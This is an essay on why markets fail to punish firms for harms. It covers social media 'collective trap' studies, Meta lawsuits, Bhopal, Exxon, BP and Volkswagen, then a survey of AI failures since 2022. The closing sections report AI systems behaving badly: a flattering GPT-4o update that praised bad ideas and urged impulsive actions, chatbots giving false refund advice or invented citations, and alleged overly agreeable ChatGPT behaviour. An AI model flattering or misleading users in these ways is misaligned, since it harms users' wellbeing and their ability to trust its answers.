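A social media platform may lose very few of the users it harms, even though they are counterparties and could be expected to leave. Asbestos workers and DuPont's neighbors could not act on a danger nobody had told them about, but most social media users have heard that it may be bad for them, and they can delete an app in seconds for free.

### Users who pay with their attention

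Instagram is free to use. Its owner, Meta, earns its money from advertisers, who pay to reach Instagram's users. A company that advertises running shoes on Instagram gets what it paid for as long as people keep looking at the app, even if looking at it makes some of them miserable. The company therefore has little reason to stop advertising there until users leave.

Users can therefore punish the platform only by spending less time on it. Suppose a platform earns $60 a year from showing ads to one user. If she becomes unhappy and cuts her use by a tenth, the platform loses about $6.

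Habit makes even that small loss less likely. Someone who decides on Sunday to use Instagram less may open it at the bus stop on Monday without thinking. Friends also make it harder to leave. A person can switch brands of space heater without asking anyone, but if she leaves the app where her friends make weekend plans, she may stop hearing about those plans.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

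In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much friends affect users' willingness to leave a platform. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

People often answer such questions carelessly when no money is involved, so the researchers attached real payments to the answers. Each student chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for a certain payment. The researchers then raised or lowered the payment until they knew her minimum price to within $20. A computer would draw a random offer for one student at each university. If the offer was above her minimum, she would deactivate and receive the computer's offer, not her minimum. Students therefore did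 best to answer truthfully, because a student who exaggerated her minimum could miss an offer she would have accepted, and one who understated it could have to deactivate for too little.

The researchers then described a much larger study, in which all participating students at her university might deactivate their accounts together. They asked how much she would need to be paid to quit if the others had also been offered money. Finally, they asked her to imagine that she had been picked to decide for everyone, including herself. If she chose to deactivate all the accounts without payment, they asked whether she would give up $20, $100 or more to do it.

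| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need to be paid, to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need to be paid, if the others were also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Non-users would pay, for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

A company that looked only at the top row would conclude that its users love the product. But the price of quitting alone has two parts. Let *v* be what TikTok is worth to a user compared with a world where nobody has it, and *d* the cost of being without it while everyone else has it. Quitting alone costs her *v* + *d*. The average user would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok altogether, so *v* is −$24, and

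−24 + *d* = 55,

which makes *d* $79. On this reckoning, the average student stays because being left out would be worse, and gets nothing from TikTok that makes up for its existence. Non-users already bear the cost of being left out, and the $65 they would pay is not far from $79.

When the researchers asked users why they stayed on a platform they would rather not have, the most common answer was fear of missing out. Others mentioned entertainment, information and addiction, according to a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also point out that a company in this position can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, without improving the product itself.

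The drivers who kept buying leaded gasoline were in a similar trap, but a driver who switched to unleaded gained almost nothing, whereas a student who quits TikTok alone ends up worse off. An agreement among the students to quit would not be enough. The second row of the table suggests that even if many others left, the average user would still want to be paid $39 to stay away, so each student would be tempted to go back.

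The large study never took place because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, their condition for running it. They concede that this came close to deception. Students in the Instagram version estimated, on average, about a 45% chance that the study would happen, so most had some reason to answer seriously.

The sample is a bigger problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The TikTok result also looks weaker when users are asked a different question. Although 60% would pay for a month in which everyone quit, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some may have wanted a break from the app without wanting it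 abolished. Instagram users would pay an average of $6 for such a month, which is close to zero, and slightly more than half would want to be paid instead. The experiment is good evidence that many students are trapped, but it does not establish that most users of either app are.

When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, users wanted to keep the apps even if everyone else had to give them up too, so the students did not simply dislike technology.

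### What happens when people quit alone

If quitting made people much happier, more of them might put up with missing out. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested whether it does, run before the 2020 US election. The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. About a quarter, chosen at random, could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

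People who stayed off Facebook for the full six weeks felt better by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who stayed off Instagram by 0.041. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone in the middle of the group ahead of about 2% of the others. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in an earlier review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one because it could be due to chance once the researchers account for the many other outcomes they tested.

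Phone records suggest the effects were small partly because people replaced one app with others. People who gave up Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who gave up Facebook spent most of theirs on them.

Meta's researchers and outside academics ran the study together, but Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication. The results apply to adults who were willing to quit for $25 a week, in the weeks before a tense election. They also provide little evidence about what would happen if everyone quit. If Instagram hurts people partly because their friends look at it instead of meeting them, a person who quits alone would still be harmed in that way.

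An individual user, though, can only choose whether to quit while others stay, so market discipline depends on that choice. A user who gains so little from quitting alone has little reason to punish the platform, even if it does a lot of harm to users as a group.

### Did social media cause the decline in teenagers' mental health?

Young people's emotional state worsened by about 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, according to a different index that Allcott and colleagues cite for comparison. Social media spread over the same years, and psychologists such as Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that it contributed to the decline. Others, such as Candice Odgers, doubt that the evidence supports this.

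Some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people comes from Facebook's early days. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students at colleges with and without it. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Students at the same college got access at about the same time, so the study could pick up harms that an experiment on scattered individuals would miss. However, Facebook did not yet have a news feed, and its effects two decades later could be quite different.

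The average effects in the deactivation experiments are small, which counts against the claim that social media caused most of the decline. But the Instagram effect seems to come mainly from women aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age and sex to the teenage girls Haidt worries about most. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Neither experiment included anyone under 18.

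Most of the remaining evidence consists of correlations, and one review covered 226 such studies. These correlations may arise because unhappiness leads teenagers to use their phones more. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in no consistent direction, so a correlation can overstate or understate the harm.

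Social media probably harms some young people, but it is much less certain that it explains most of the national decline in their mental health. This uncertainty protects the companies, because a parent whose daughter becomes depressed at 14 can't tell whether Instagram caused it. Even a parent who is sure can't easily take her off it without cutting her off from her friends.

### Leaks, verdicts and a settlement

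In 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles based on leaked documents, including Meta's own research into how Instagram affected teenage girls. The articles gave users a reason to leave, but Meta's revenue grew from about $118 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. It might have grown faster without the leaks, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers.

The articles did prompt state prosecutors from both parties to investigate, and 29 states sued Meta together in 2023, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states accused the company of designing features to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, later testified about internal surveys of how often users encountered bullying,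 self-harm and violence. He said Meta had instead published figures on violations of its content rules, which gave "a false impression of safety", according to *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026).

In March 2026, in one of the first verdicts, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and set a penalty of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

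The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. A federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post, so her lawyers based her case on design features such as autoplay. The jury found YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram, negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

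The verdict does not settle the scientific dispute, because a jury can reasonably decide that Instagram harmed one heavy user even if the app explains little of the national trend. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The states' case went to trial in Oakland in August and ended in its second week. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to 47 states and several other jurisdictions. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Reports of the total range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion, partly because about $5 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do. *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at about $12.7 billion, spread over ten years.

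At its 2025 rate, Meta takes in about $550 million a day. The last column below divides each sum by that rate:

| | Amount | Time for Meta to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico jury | $375 million | 16 hours |
| New Mexico judge | $567 million | 1 day |
| Settlement with the states | Up to $17.1 billion | 1 month |
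| What the states' lawyers had called a realistic target | About $200 billion | 1 year |

Profit is a better measure of Meta's ability to pay than revenue, because most of the revenue goes to costs. Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, so the full settlement would take more than a quarter of one year's profit. But the guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, or about 2% of that profit. Meta had warned in its court filings that the states' way of counting violations could in theory produce penalties of $1.4 trillion, close to the company's entire value.

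The private lawsuits continued after the settlement. Kaley's was the first of nearly 2,500 in one California proceeding. If every plaintiff won what she did, the total would be about $15 billion, though many will probably settle for less or lose. On October 28, Euronews' *Social media on trial again* (2026) reported that Meta and Snap were about to face another jury. Meta then settled with an 18-year-old plaintiff, a week after settling with another in the same suit, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Snap was still a defendant as of October 30.

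### Why Meta's shares did not fall

Investors did not seem upset by the settlement with the states. Meta's shares rose before the market opened but were down 0.4% in early trading, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026). The shares rose roughly 1% on the day, according to The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026).

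Relief that the case would cost less than expected could explain the rise in Meta's shares just as well as indifference to harm to teenagers. Meta was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so a 1% rise added about $14 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, the guaranteed payments are worth about $10 billion today. If relief explains the whole rise, investors must previously have expected the case to cost about $24 billion. They would have expected that if, for example, they saw a 12% chance of a $200 billion judgment and otherwise no penalty.

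Several market analysts told Reuters much the same thing. Among them, Chris Beauchamp of the broker IG said investors seemed relieved that the penalty was not more severe. A 1% rise is also small enough to be chance, and the figure is not adjusted for the movement of the whole market, as it would be in an event study.

The share price on settlement day is poor evidence of whether Meta lost customers, because the accusations had been public for almost five years and the price already reflected any users whom investors expected to leave over them. The News International also reports that the deal left Meta's system for targeting advertisements untouched. If that reassured investors, they expected users to stay and advertisers to keep paying.

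### Time limits that depend on rivals

Meta also agreed to change its apps for users under 18. It will limit them by default to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and they can lift the limit only with a parent's permission. It will also block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta will hide like counts and turn off autoplay by default. An independent auditor will check its compliance every year for five years. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the deal was too weak.

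Roughly $5 billion of the deal is not guaranteed. Meta owes it only if TikTok and YouTube (and Snap, in Bond's account) adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta will also tighten its own limits to one hour a day and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and keep them for ten years instead of five.

A two-hour limit for teenagers on all apps would suit Meta, which would rather not be the only company to impose one. But its argument that restricted teenagers "simply move to another" app fits what Allcott and colleagues saw in adults' phone records. It also fits the collective trap, because a teenager's friends can still meet on another app when only one is limited. If every app is limited, she misses less by logging off.

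Some governments are going further and removing children from social media all at once. Bond reports that Australia banned under-16s in 2025 and that Britain, Canada, Denmark, Indonesia and New Zealand have said they will follow. A similar French law for children under 15 was blocked on constitutional grounds in August 2026. The trap experiment gives these bans some support, but it measured what college students with an average age of 21 would pay and included no 14-year-olds.

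## Who paid after harm to outsiders became visible

People poisoned by leaded gasoline, asbestos or PFOA had trouble seeing the harm or proving who had caused it. But when gas escapes from a factory and kills people living nearby, everyone knows by morning what happened and whose factory it was. If secrecy were all that protected firms that harm outsiders, the firm that owns the factory would pay in full, and its customers would help make it pay.

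The table compares four cases in which the public found out about the harm. It found out almost immediately in three of them, but Volkswagen hid its cheating for about seven years.

| | Bhopal gas leak (1984) | Exxon Valdez oil spill (1989) | Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2010) | Volkswagen diesels (sold from 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from act to exposure** | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none | About 7 years |
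| **Who imposed the cost** | Indian government and courts | US authorities and courts | US government | US and California regulators |
| **Sum paid** | $470 million | Over $3.4 billion, plus $507.5 million in punitive damages | $4 billion for the criminal case alone | Up to $14.7 billion in the first US settlement |
| **Estimated harm** | 5,295 deaths and over 500,000 injuries; India claimed $3.3 billion | $507.5 million in private losses, besides the damage to nature | 206 million gallons of oil in the sea | About 59 early deaths by 2015, valued at $450 million |
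| **Whether customers left** | No good measurement | No good measurement | Sales to fleet drivers fell 4.2% for five months | Unclear, because regulators stopped sales of new diesels |

The size of the payments had little to do with the number of people hurt. The Bhopal leak killed far more people than the other three combined, but the plant's owner paid the least.

### Bhopal: a court that could not reach the money

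On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a factory in Bhopal, India. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India, and the American chemical company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of that firm. Official records list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*.

The victims knew whom to blame, but they struggled to find a court that could make the company pay. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) recounts the litigation. Victims first sued in New York, where Union Carbide was based. The company argued that the case belonged in India, and in 1986 an American judge agreed, partly because the witnesses and evidence were there. The Indian government, which had given itself the sole right to represent the victims, then sued in Bhopal for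 about $3.3 billion.

Union Carbide's assets in India were worth about $63 million at the exchange rate of the time. To collect more, India would have had to take its judgment to an American court, where the company could have argued that India's stricter rules on liability had denied it a fair process. The two sides settled for $470 million in February 1989, after what the 2023 judges call "possibly" a "little nudge" from the Supreme Court. The settlement was 14% of the claim, but more than seven times the value of the company's assets in India.

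The court had assumed 3,000 deaths. Its rough budget left about $44 million for deaths, or $15,000 per death. It had also allowed for 50,000 minor injuries, but the authorities eventually counted 527,894. In 2010 the government asked the court to make Union Carbide, by then part of Dow Chemical, add to the settlement. The court refused in 2023, reasoning that a settlement is either valid or set aside, and that nobody had shown fraud.

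The judges had a fair case that the fund was adequate by Indian standards. Interest and a falling rupee had let the government roughly double its payments in rupees, and an official had found that victims received nearly six times what Indian road accident victims did. But although the leak was sudden, some of the harm was slow to appear. In 1991 the court had told the government to insure about 100,000 people who might fall ill later, including children not yet born. The government never did, and the 2023 judges called this "gross negligence".

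Criminal punishment took even longer. The 1989 settlement dropped all charges, including a culpable homicide charge against Union Carbide's former chairman. The court restored the criminal case in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm’s Immunity*. The Free Press Journal's *Bhopal gas tragedy SC dismisses plea seeking additional funds from Union Carbide* reports that a Bhopal court sentenced seven executives of the Indian subsidiary in June 2010, more than 25 years after the leak.

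### Exxon: from $5 billion to $507.5 million

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. Its captain had drunk five double vodkas before leaving port, according to the court record cited in Fortune's *Supreme Court slashes $2.5B Exxon Valdez award* (2008).

Exxon paid a lot with little resistance. It spent $2.1 billion on the cleanup, $900 million to settle a civil lawsuit and $303 million on voluntary payments to private parties. These figures come from the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Court Continues Welcome Trend of Reigning in Excessive Punitive Awards* (2008), which favors limiting punitive damages. Exxon's *Petitioners' Opening Brief* to the Supreme Court puts the total, with fines and other expenses, at over $3.4 billion.

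The long fight was over punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant and discourage others. In 1994 a jury awarded $5 billion to fishermen and other Alaskans. The Ninth Circuit appeals court halved this to $2.5 billion. Exxon objected that the judge had told the jury to punish it only for private losses, such as fishermen's lost income, and that the reduced award was still five times those losses.

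On June 25, 2008, the Supreme Court voted five to three to reduce the award again. It held that punitive damages in the case should not exceed compensatory damages, which were $507.5 million, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Overturns $2.5B in Exxon Punitives, Sets 1-1 Ratio*. The dissenters thought any such limit should come from Congress. Justice Breyer added that the jury could reasonably have believed that Exxon knowingly let a relapsed alcoholic command the ship.

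The U.S. Supreme Court (2008) split evenly on whether a shipowner owes punitive damages for its agents' conduct, so one more vote for Exxon might have wiped out the award. The Court also ordered the plaintiffs to pay Exxon $14,324 toward its costs. It left the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Exxon owed interest, which at 5% a year from the jury's verdict would have about doubled the award.

Without interest, the $507.5 million award was trivial for ExxonMobil. The company had made $40.61 billion the year before (Sarro, 2008, *U.S. Supreme Court slashes punitive damages in Exxon Mobil Shipping Company*), so the award was less than five days' profit. Most of the deterrent came from the earlier $3.4 billion, which was nearly seven times as large and, unlike the award, did not take 19 years to settle.

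### What drivers did to BP

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP's gasoline was as good as before, so a driver who boycotted the company gained nothing personally. Drivers' reactions are therefore a good test of whether customers will punish a firm for harming outsiders.

Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014), in *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship*, studied about 5,500 gas stations in the eastern and central United States. They compared BP stations with stations in zip codes that had no BP. They measured prices as the pump price minus the local wholesale price. Their sales data covered only purchases made with a fuel card that businesses and towns give their drivers, who may not behave like other motorists.

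The researchers then subtracted the change at other stations from the change at BP stations. For example, if margins rose by 5 cents a gallon elsewhere and by 3.9 cents at BP, they would estimate that the spill lowered BP's margins by 1.1 cents a gallon.

| | Price at BP stations, relative to others | Fleet sales at BP stations, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Worst month | −2.9 cents a gallon (May) | −7.5% (June) |
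| Average, late April to mid-September | −1.1 cents a gallon | −4.2% |
| Mid-September to December | Recovered | Still lower |

Customers did punish BP, and in the worst month the lower price cut a typical station's margin by about 18%. This is evidence against the assumption that a firm loses no business when it harms outsiders. But the reaction was strongest in May and June, when Google searches for "oil spill" peaked, and prices had recovered by the end of the year.

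Much of the punishment also missed BP. Independent dealers own or lease most American gas stations and sell a brand's fuel under contract. Suppose a station sells 100,000 gallons a month at the typical margin of 16.3 cents, so it makes $16,300. If it sells 4.2% fewer gallons and makes 1.1 cents less on each, it makes about $14,600. Five months of this cost it about $8,700. If 10,000 stations had each lost that much, the total would have been $87 million. BP agreed to pay the US government $4 billion in November 2012 to settle the criminal case, about 46 times as much. (The $87 million leaves out the sales that BP stations kept losing after September, but these would have to be enormous to close the gap.)

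### Green advertising as insurance

Between 2000 and 2008, BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new sun-shaped logo and advertisements about the environment. By 2008, a third of people in one survey thought of BP as a green brand. Barrage and colleagues found that prices fell less after the spill where BP had advertised more, even though drivers there might have felt especially cheated.

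BP might have advertised most where people already liked it, so the researchers used elections to isolate the effect of advertising. Political advertisements crowd out other advertisements, so BP advertised less in cities with more elections for mayor, governor or senator. The law sets election dates years ahead, so they should be unrelated to how people felt about BP. The researchers estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in a local market reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, more than the average fall of 1.1 cents.

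The advertising had no clear effect on fleet sales. But in the months after the spill, BP's share of gas stations fell by about 6% in areas where it had advertised little, probably because some owners switched brands. The share showed no detectable fall where BP had advertised a lot. The paper describes this last result as only suggestive, since its analysis could not account for everything BP and its rivals did later.

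Klein and Leffler treat advertising as collateral, but BP's advertising worked more like insurance. Barrage and colleagues think it persuaded people that the spill was bad luck, but a national commission traced the blowout to "identifiable mistakes" by BP and its contractors and said that many of the risky decisions had clearly saved them time and money. A firm that can soften its customers' anger in advance by advertising has less reason to spend money on safer drilling.

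### Whether BP's costs were large enough to deter

The $4 billion covers only the criminal case, and BP also paid for the cleanup, compensation and civil penalties. The criminal penalties alone should make a careful company spend heavily on safety. Suppose an extra test on a well costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a blowout by half a percentage point. The test saves 0.5% of $4 billion, or $20 million, in expected criminal penalties, which is four times its cost. The company also can't count on a blowout going unnoticed or on paying decades later.

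This deterrent came from the federal government, which could prosecute BP for environmental crimes. Drivers contributed very little to it.

It also failed to prevent the spill. Every oil company knew what the Exxon Valdez had cost, and BP and its contractors still took the risks that the commission described. One explanation is that they underestimated the odds of a blowout, since a penalty deters only people who think the accident might happen. If managers believe that the test reduces the chance of a blowout by only a tenth of a percentage point, they expect it to save them $4 million, and skipping it seems profitable if the test costs more than that.

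### Volkswagen: one deception, two sets of victims

Volkswagen is the clearest case of one act that harmed both customers and outsiders. From 2008 it sold nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and soot. Buyers did not get the "clean diesel" they had paid for, and outsiders breathed the extra pollution.

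Researchers discovered the excess emissions, which no customer had noticed by driving the car. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test cars on the road, and a Jetta and a Passat were far dirtier than in the laboratory. Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014, but this did not fix the problem. Regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesels, and the company admitted the cheating. Because the refusal meant nobody could buy a new Volkswagen diesel, it is hard to tell whether customers would have left.

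EPA's *Volkswagen to Spend Up to $14.7 Billion to Settle Allegations of Cheating* (2016) sets out the first US settlement:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying back or fixing cars, and compensating owners and lessees | Up to $10.03 billion | 68% |
| Projects to reduce nitrogen oxides | $2.7 billion | 18% |
| Promoting zero-emission vehicles | $2 billion | 14% |

Volkswagen's settlement left civil penalties, larger diesel engines and any criminal charges for later. In a separate deal over consumer protection law, the company promised $603 million to Puerto Rico, the District of Columbia and 44 states, according to ABA Journal's *Volkswagen to pay $15.3B to resolve emissions-cheating claims*.

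The owners' share of the Volkswagen emissions settlement comes to about $21,000 per car. An owner could sell the car back for $12,500 to $44,000, depending on its model and condition. PBS NewsHour's *Volkswagen to pay $15 billion in U.S. emissions settlement* (2016) reports payments to owners of $5,100 to $10,000 each.

Barrett and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution up to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150, and they value this harm at about $450 million. Barrett told MIT News that the victims lose a decade or more of life on average (*Volkswagen emissions cheat cause 60 premature deaths*). *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimates 5 to 50 premature deaths for each year that the cars were in use. The two studies' estimates are compatible but imprecise.

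Customers got roughly $10 billion for cars that mostly ran well, while $4.7 billion went toward addressing the pollution that killed people. These figures overstate the gap between customers and outsiders, because the buyback also helped outsiders. Barrett and colleagues estimate that fixing or removing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 further early deaths, a benefit valued at $840 million. The settlement required Volkswagen to fix or remove at least 85% of the cars or pay more toward reducing pollution.

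On these estimates, Volkswagen also paid more than the environmental harm cost. Even if the cars had stayed on the road until they wore out, the damage to health would have come to about $1.3 billion, and Volkswagen paid $4.7 billion. DuPont, by contrast, paid far less than the cost of the harm it did.

None of the $4.7 billion went to the families of the dead, because nobody knows who they are. A lung patient in Los Angeles could never have proved in court that a stranger's Passat had shortened her life. Regulators only had to prove that the cars broke the rules, and the evidence was in the cars' software. The Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars. A law that sets a penalty for each violation can make a firm pay for deaths that no individual victim could trace to it.

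### What predicts punishment

Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since people remember them partly because they were so extreme. But comparing them with the slower harms suggests which features make a firm likely to pay.

Companies are more likely to be punished for a sudden event because it leaves little doubt about the cause. Kehoe argued that lead had always been present in human blood, but nobody could argue that oil had always been on Alaska's beaches. Pictures of the damage also keep the public interested, and drivers punished BP most while its spill was in the news. Punishment is also more likely when there is only one culprit. The oil in Alaska could be traced to a single Exxon tanker, while the lead in a person's blood can't be traced to a single company.

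Volkswagen paid billions without a sudden event or shocking pictures, so neither is necessary to make a company pay. Regulators had strong proof against a single company and a law that let them act on it. Meta's settlement with the states also came without a sudden event.

The Bhopal disaster was sudden, there were pictures of it, and the culprit was known, but Union Carbide still paid little. The victims' country seems to explain much of this. Union Carbide was an American company, and its victims were poor people in India. BP is British and Volkswagen is German, but both had harmed Americans and had a large business in the United States to lose.

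Courts and regulators value a life very differently in the two countries. Barrett and colleagues' figures, based on the EPA's recommendations, imply about $7.6 million for each early death. At that rate, the deaths at Bhopal alone would have cost about $40 billion, some 85 times the settlement. American prices roughly doubled between 1989 and 2015, so inflation explains only a small part of the gap.

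Finally, the firm has to have enough money in a place where a court can reach it. Exxon, BP and Volkswagen could pay billions and stay in business, but Johns-Manville, the asbestos maker, could not. Union Carbide had the money, but only about $63 million of it was in India.

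## AI failures since 2022, sorted by who was harmed

Volkswagen cheated its buyers and polluted strangers' air with the same software. Most AI failures mainly harm one group, which makes it easier to compare how soon each group got relief, and from whom. The table covers fifteen well-known cases that came to light or reached a court or regulator in 2022 or later. People who use a free chatbot count as counterparties, like Instagram's users. The delay runs from the start of the harm until the company first fixed it, stopped, paid or lost money over it.

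| Failure | Victims | Who acted | Cost to the company | Delay | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers and users** | | | | | |
| Error in Google's Bard demonstration (February 2023) | Nobody directly | Investors | About $100 billion of market value, for a time | 2 days | Shares recovered within months |
| Air Canada chatbot's false advice (November 2022) | One passenger | A tribunal | C$812 | 15 months | Closed |
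| Deloitte report with invented references (July 2025) | Australian government | The customer, after an academic found the errors | Last installment of a A$440,000 contract | 3 months | Closed |
| Flattering version of GPT-4o (April 2025) | ChatGPT users | OpenAI | None announced | 3 days | Withdrawn |
| Character.AI's companion chatbots (death in February 2024) | Teenage users | Families in court, then the company | Undisclosed | 21 months | Agreed to settle, January 2026 |
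| ChatGPT, families' suits (death in April 2025) | Users, some of them teenagers | Families in court, then OpenAI | Not yet known | 5 months | Dozens of private suits |
| ChatGPT, states' suits (on sale since 2022) | Users | State attorneys general | Not yet known | No ruling after almost 4 years | Nine states suing |
| Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" promises (from 2016) | Car buyers | Buyers in court | Not yet known | No payout after about 10 years | On appeal |
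| **Outsiders** | | | | | |
| Clearview AI's face database (from about 2017) | People in the photos | Privacy regulators and courts | Over €95 million in EU fines | About 4 years | EU fines hard to collect |
| False AI-written article (May 2023) | The Chinese company iFlytek | Nobody effectively | None known | No remedy known | Dispute with Baidu |
| Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian (October 2023) | The pedestrian | California regulator, then General Motors | The whole business | 22 days | Closed down |
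| Tesla Autopilot crash (April 2019) | Two bystanders | A jury | $243 million | 6 years | On appeal |
| Anthropic's pirated books (2021–22) | Authors and publishers | Authors in court | $1.5 billion | About 4 years | First court approval, September 2025 |
| Sexualized images made with Grok (from December 2025) | Women and children | Governments, then xAI | Not yet known | About 2 weeks | UK inquiry |
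| Waymo cars in a roadwork zone (November 2026) | Road crews, put at risk | California regulator | Freeway rides | 6 days | Ban in force |

### Mistakes that a buyer can check

Deloitte's case is close to how market discipline should work, except that the customer did not spot the problem itself. The consulting firm sold the Australian government a report on its welfare compliance system, and Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the works it cited did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and gave up its last payment. A government buys many reports, so a consulting firm has good reason to keep it happy.

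An Air Canada customer discovered a chatbot's error himself but got much less help from the market. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the discount to be claimed after the trip. Moffatt flew, then submitted a claim with a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay the difference.

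Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", and in February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

A sum that small gives an airline little reason to check its chatbot. Suppose the same false answer leads 100 passengers to overpay by C$650 each, and five of them go to the tribunal and win. The airline pays back C$3,250 and keeps the other C$61,750. Air Canada surely didn't plan this, and newspaper coverage around the world probably cost it more than C$812 in goodwill. But few people would give up a convenient flight because a chatbot had once misled somebody else about a refund.

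### The chatbot that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate answers that agree with them highly. The new version praised terrible ideas, and OpenAI later admitted that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users posted absurd examples over the weekend, and on Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

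That correction was very fast, but it is doubtful evidence that customers enforce safety. By OpenAI's own account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the trial. Customers' behavior had therefore favored the flattering version, and the company changed its mind because of public embarrassment.

Many users remained attached to GPT-4o even without that update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

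Several families allege that ChatGPT's ordinary agreeableness did much greater harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide two weeks before the April update, so withdrawing the update could not have helped him. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings and marketing ChatGPT to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued in their own courts, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built age-specific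 protections, including break reminders, and wants rules that cover the whole industry.

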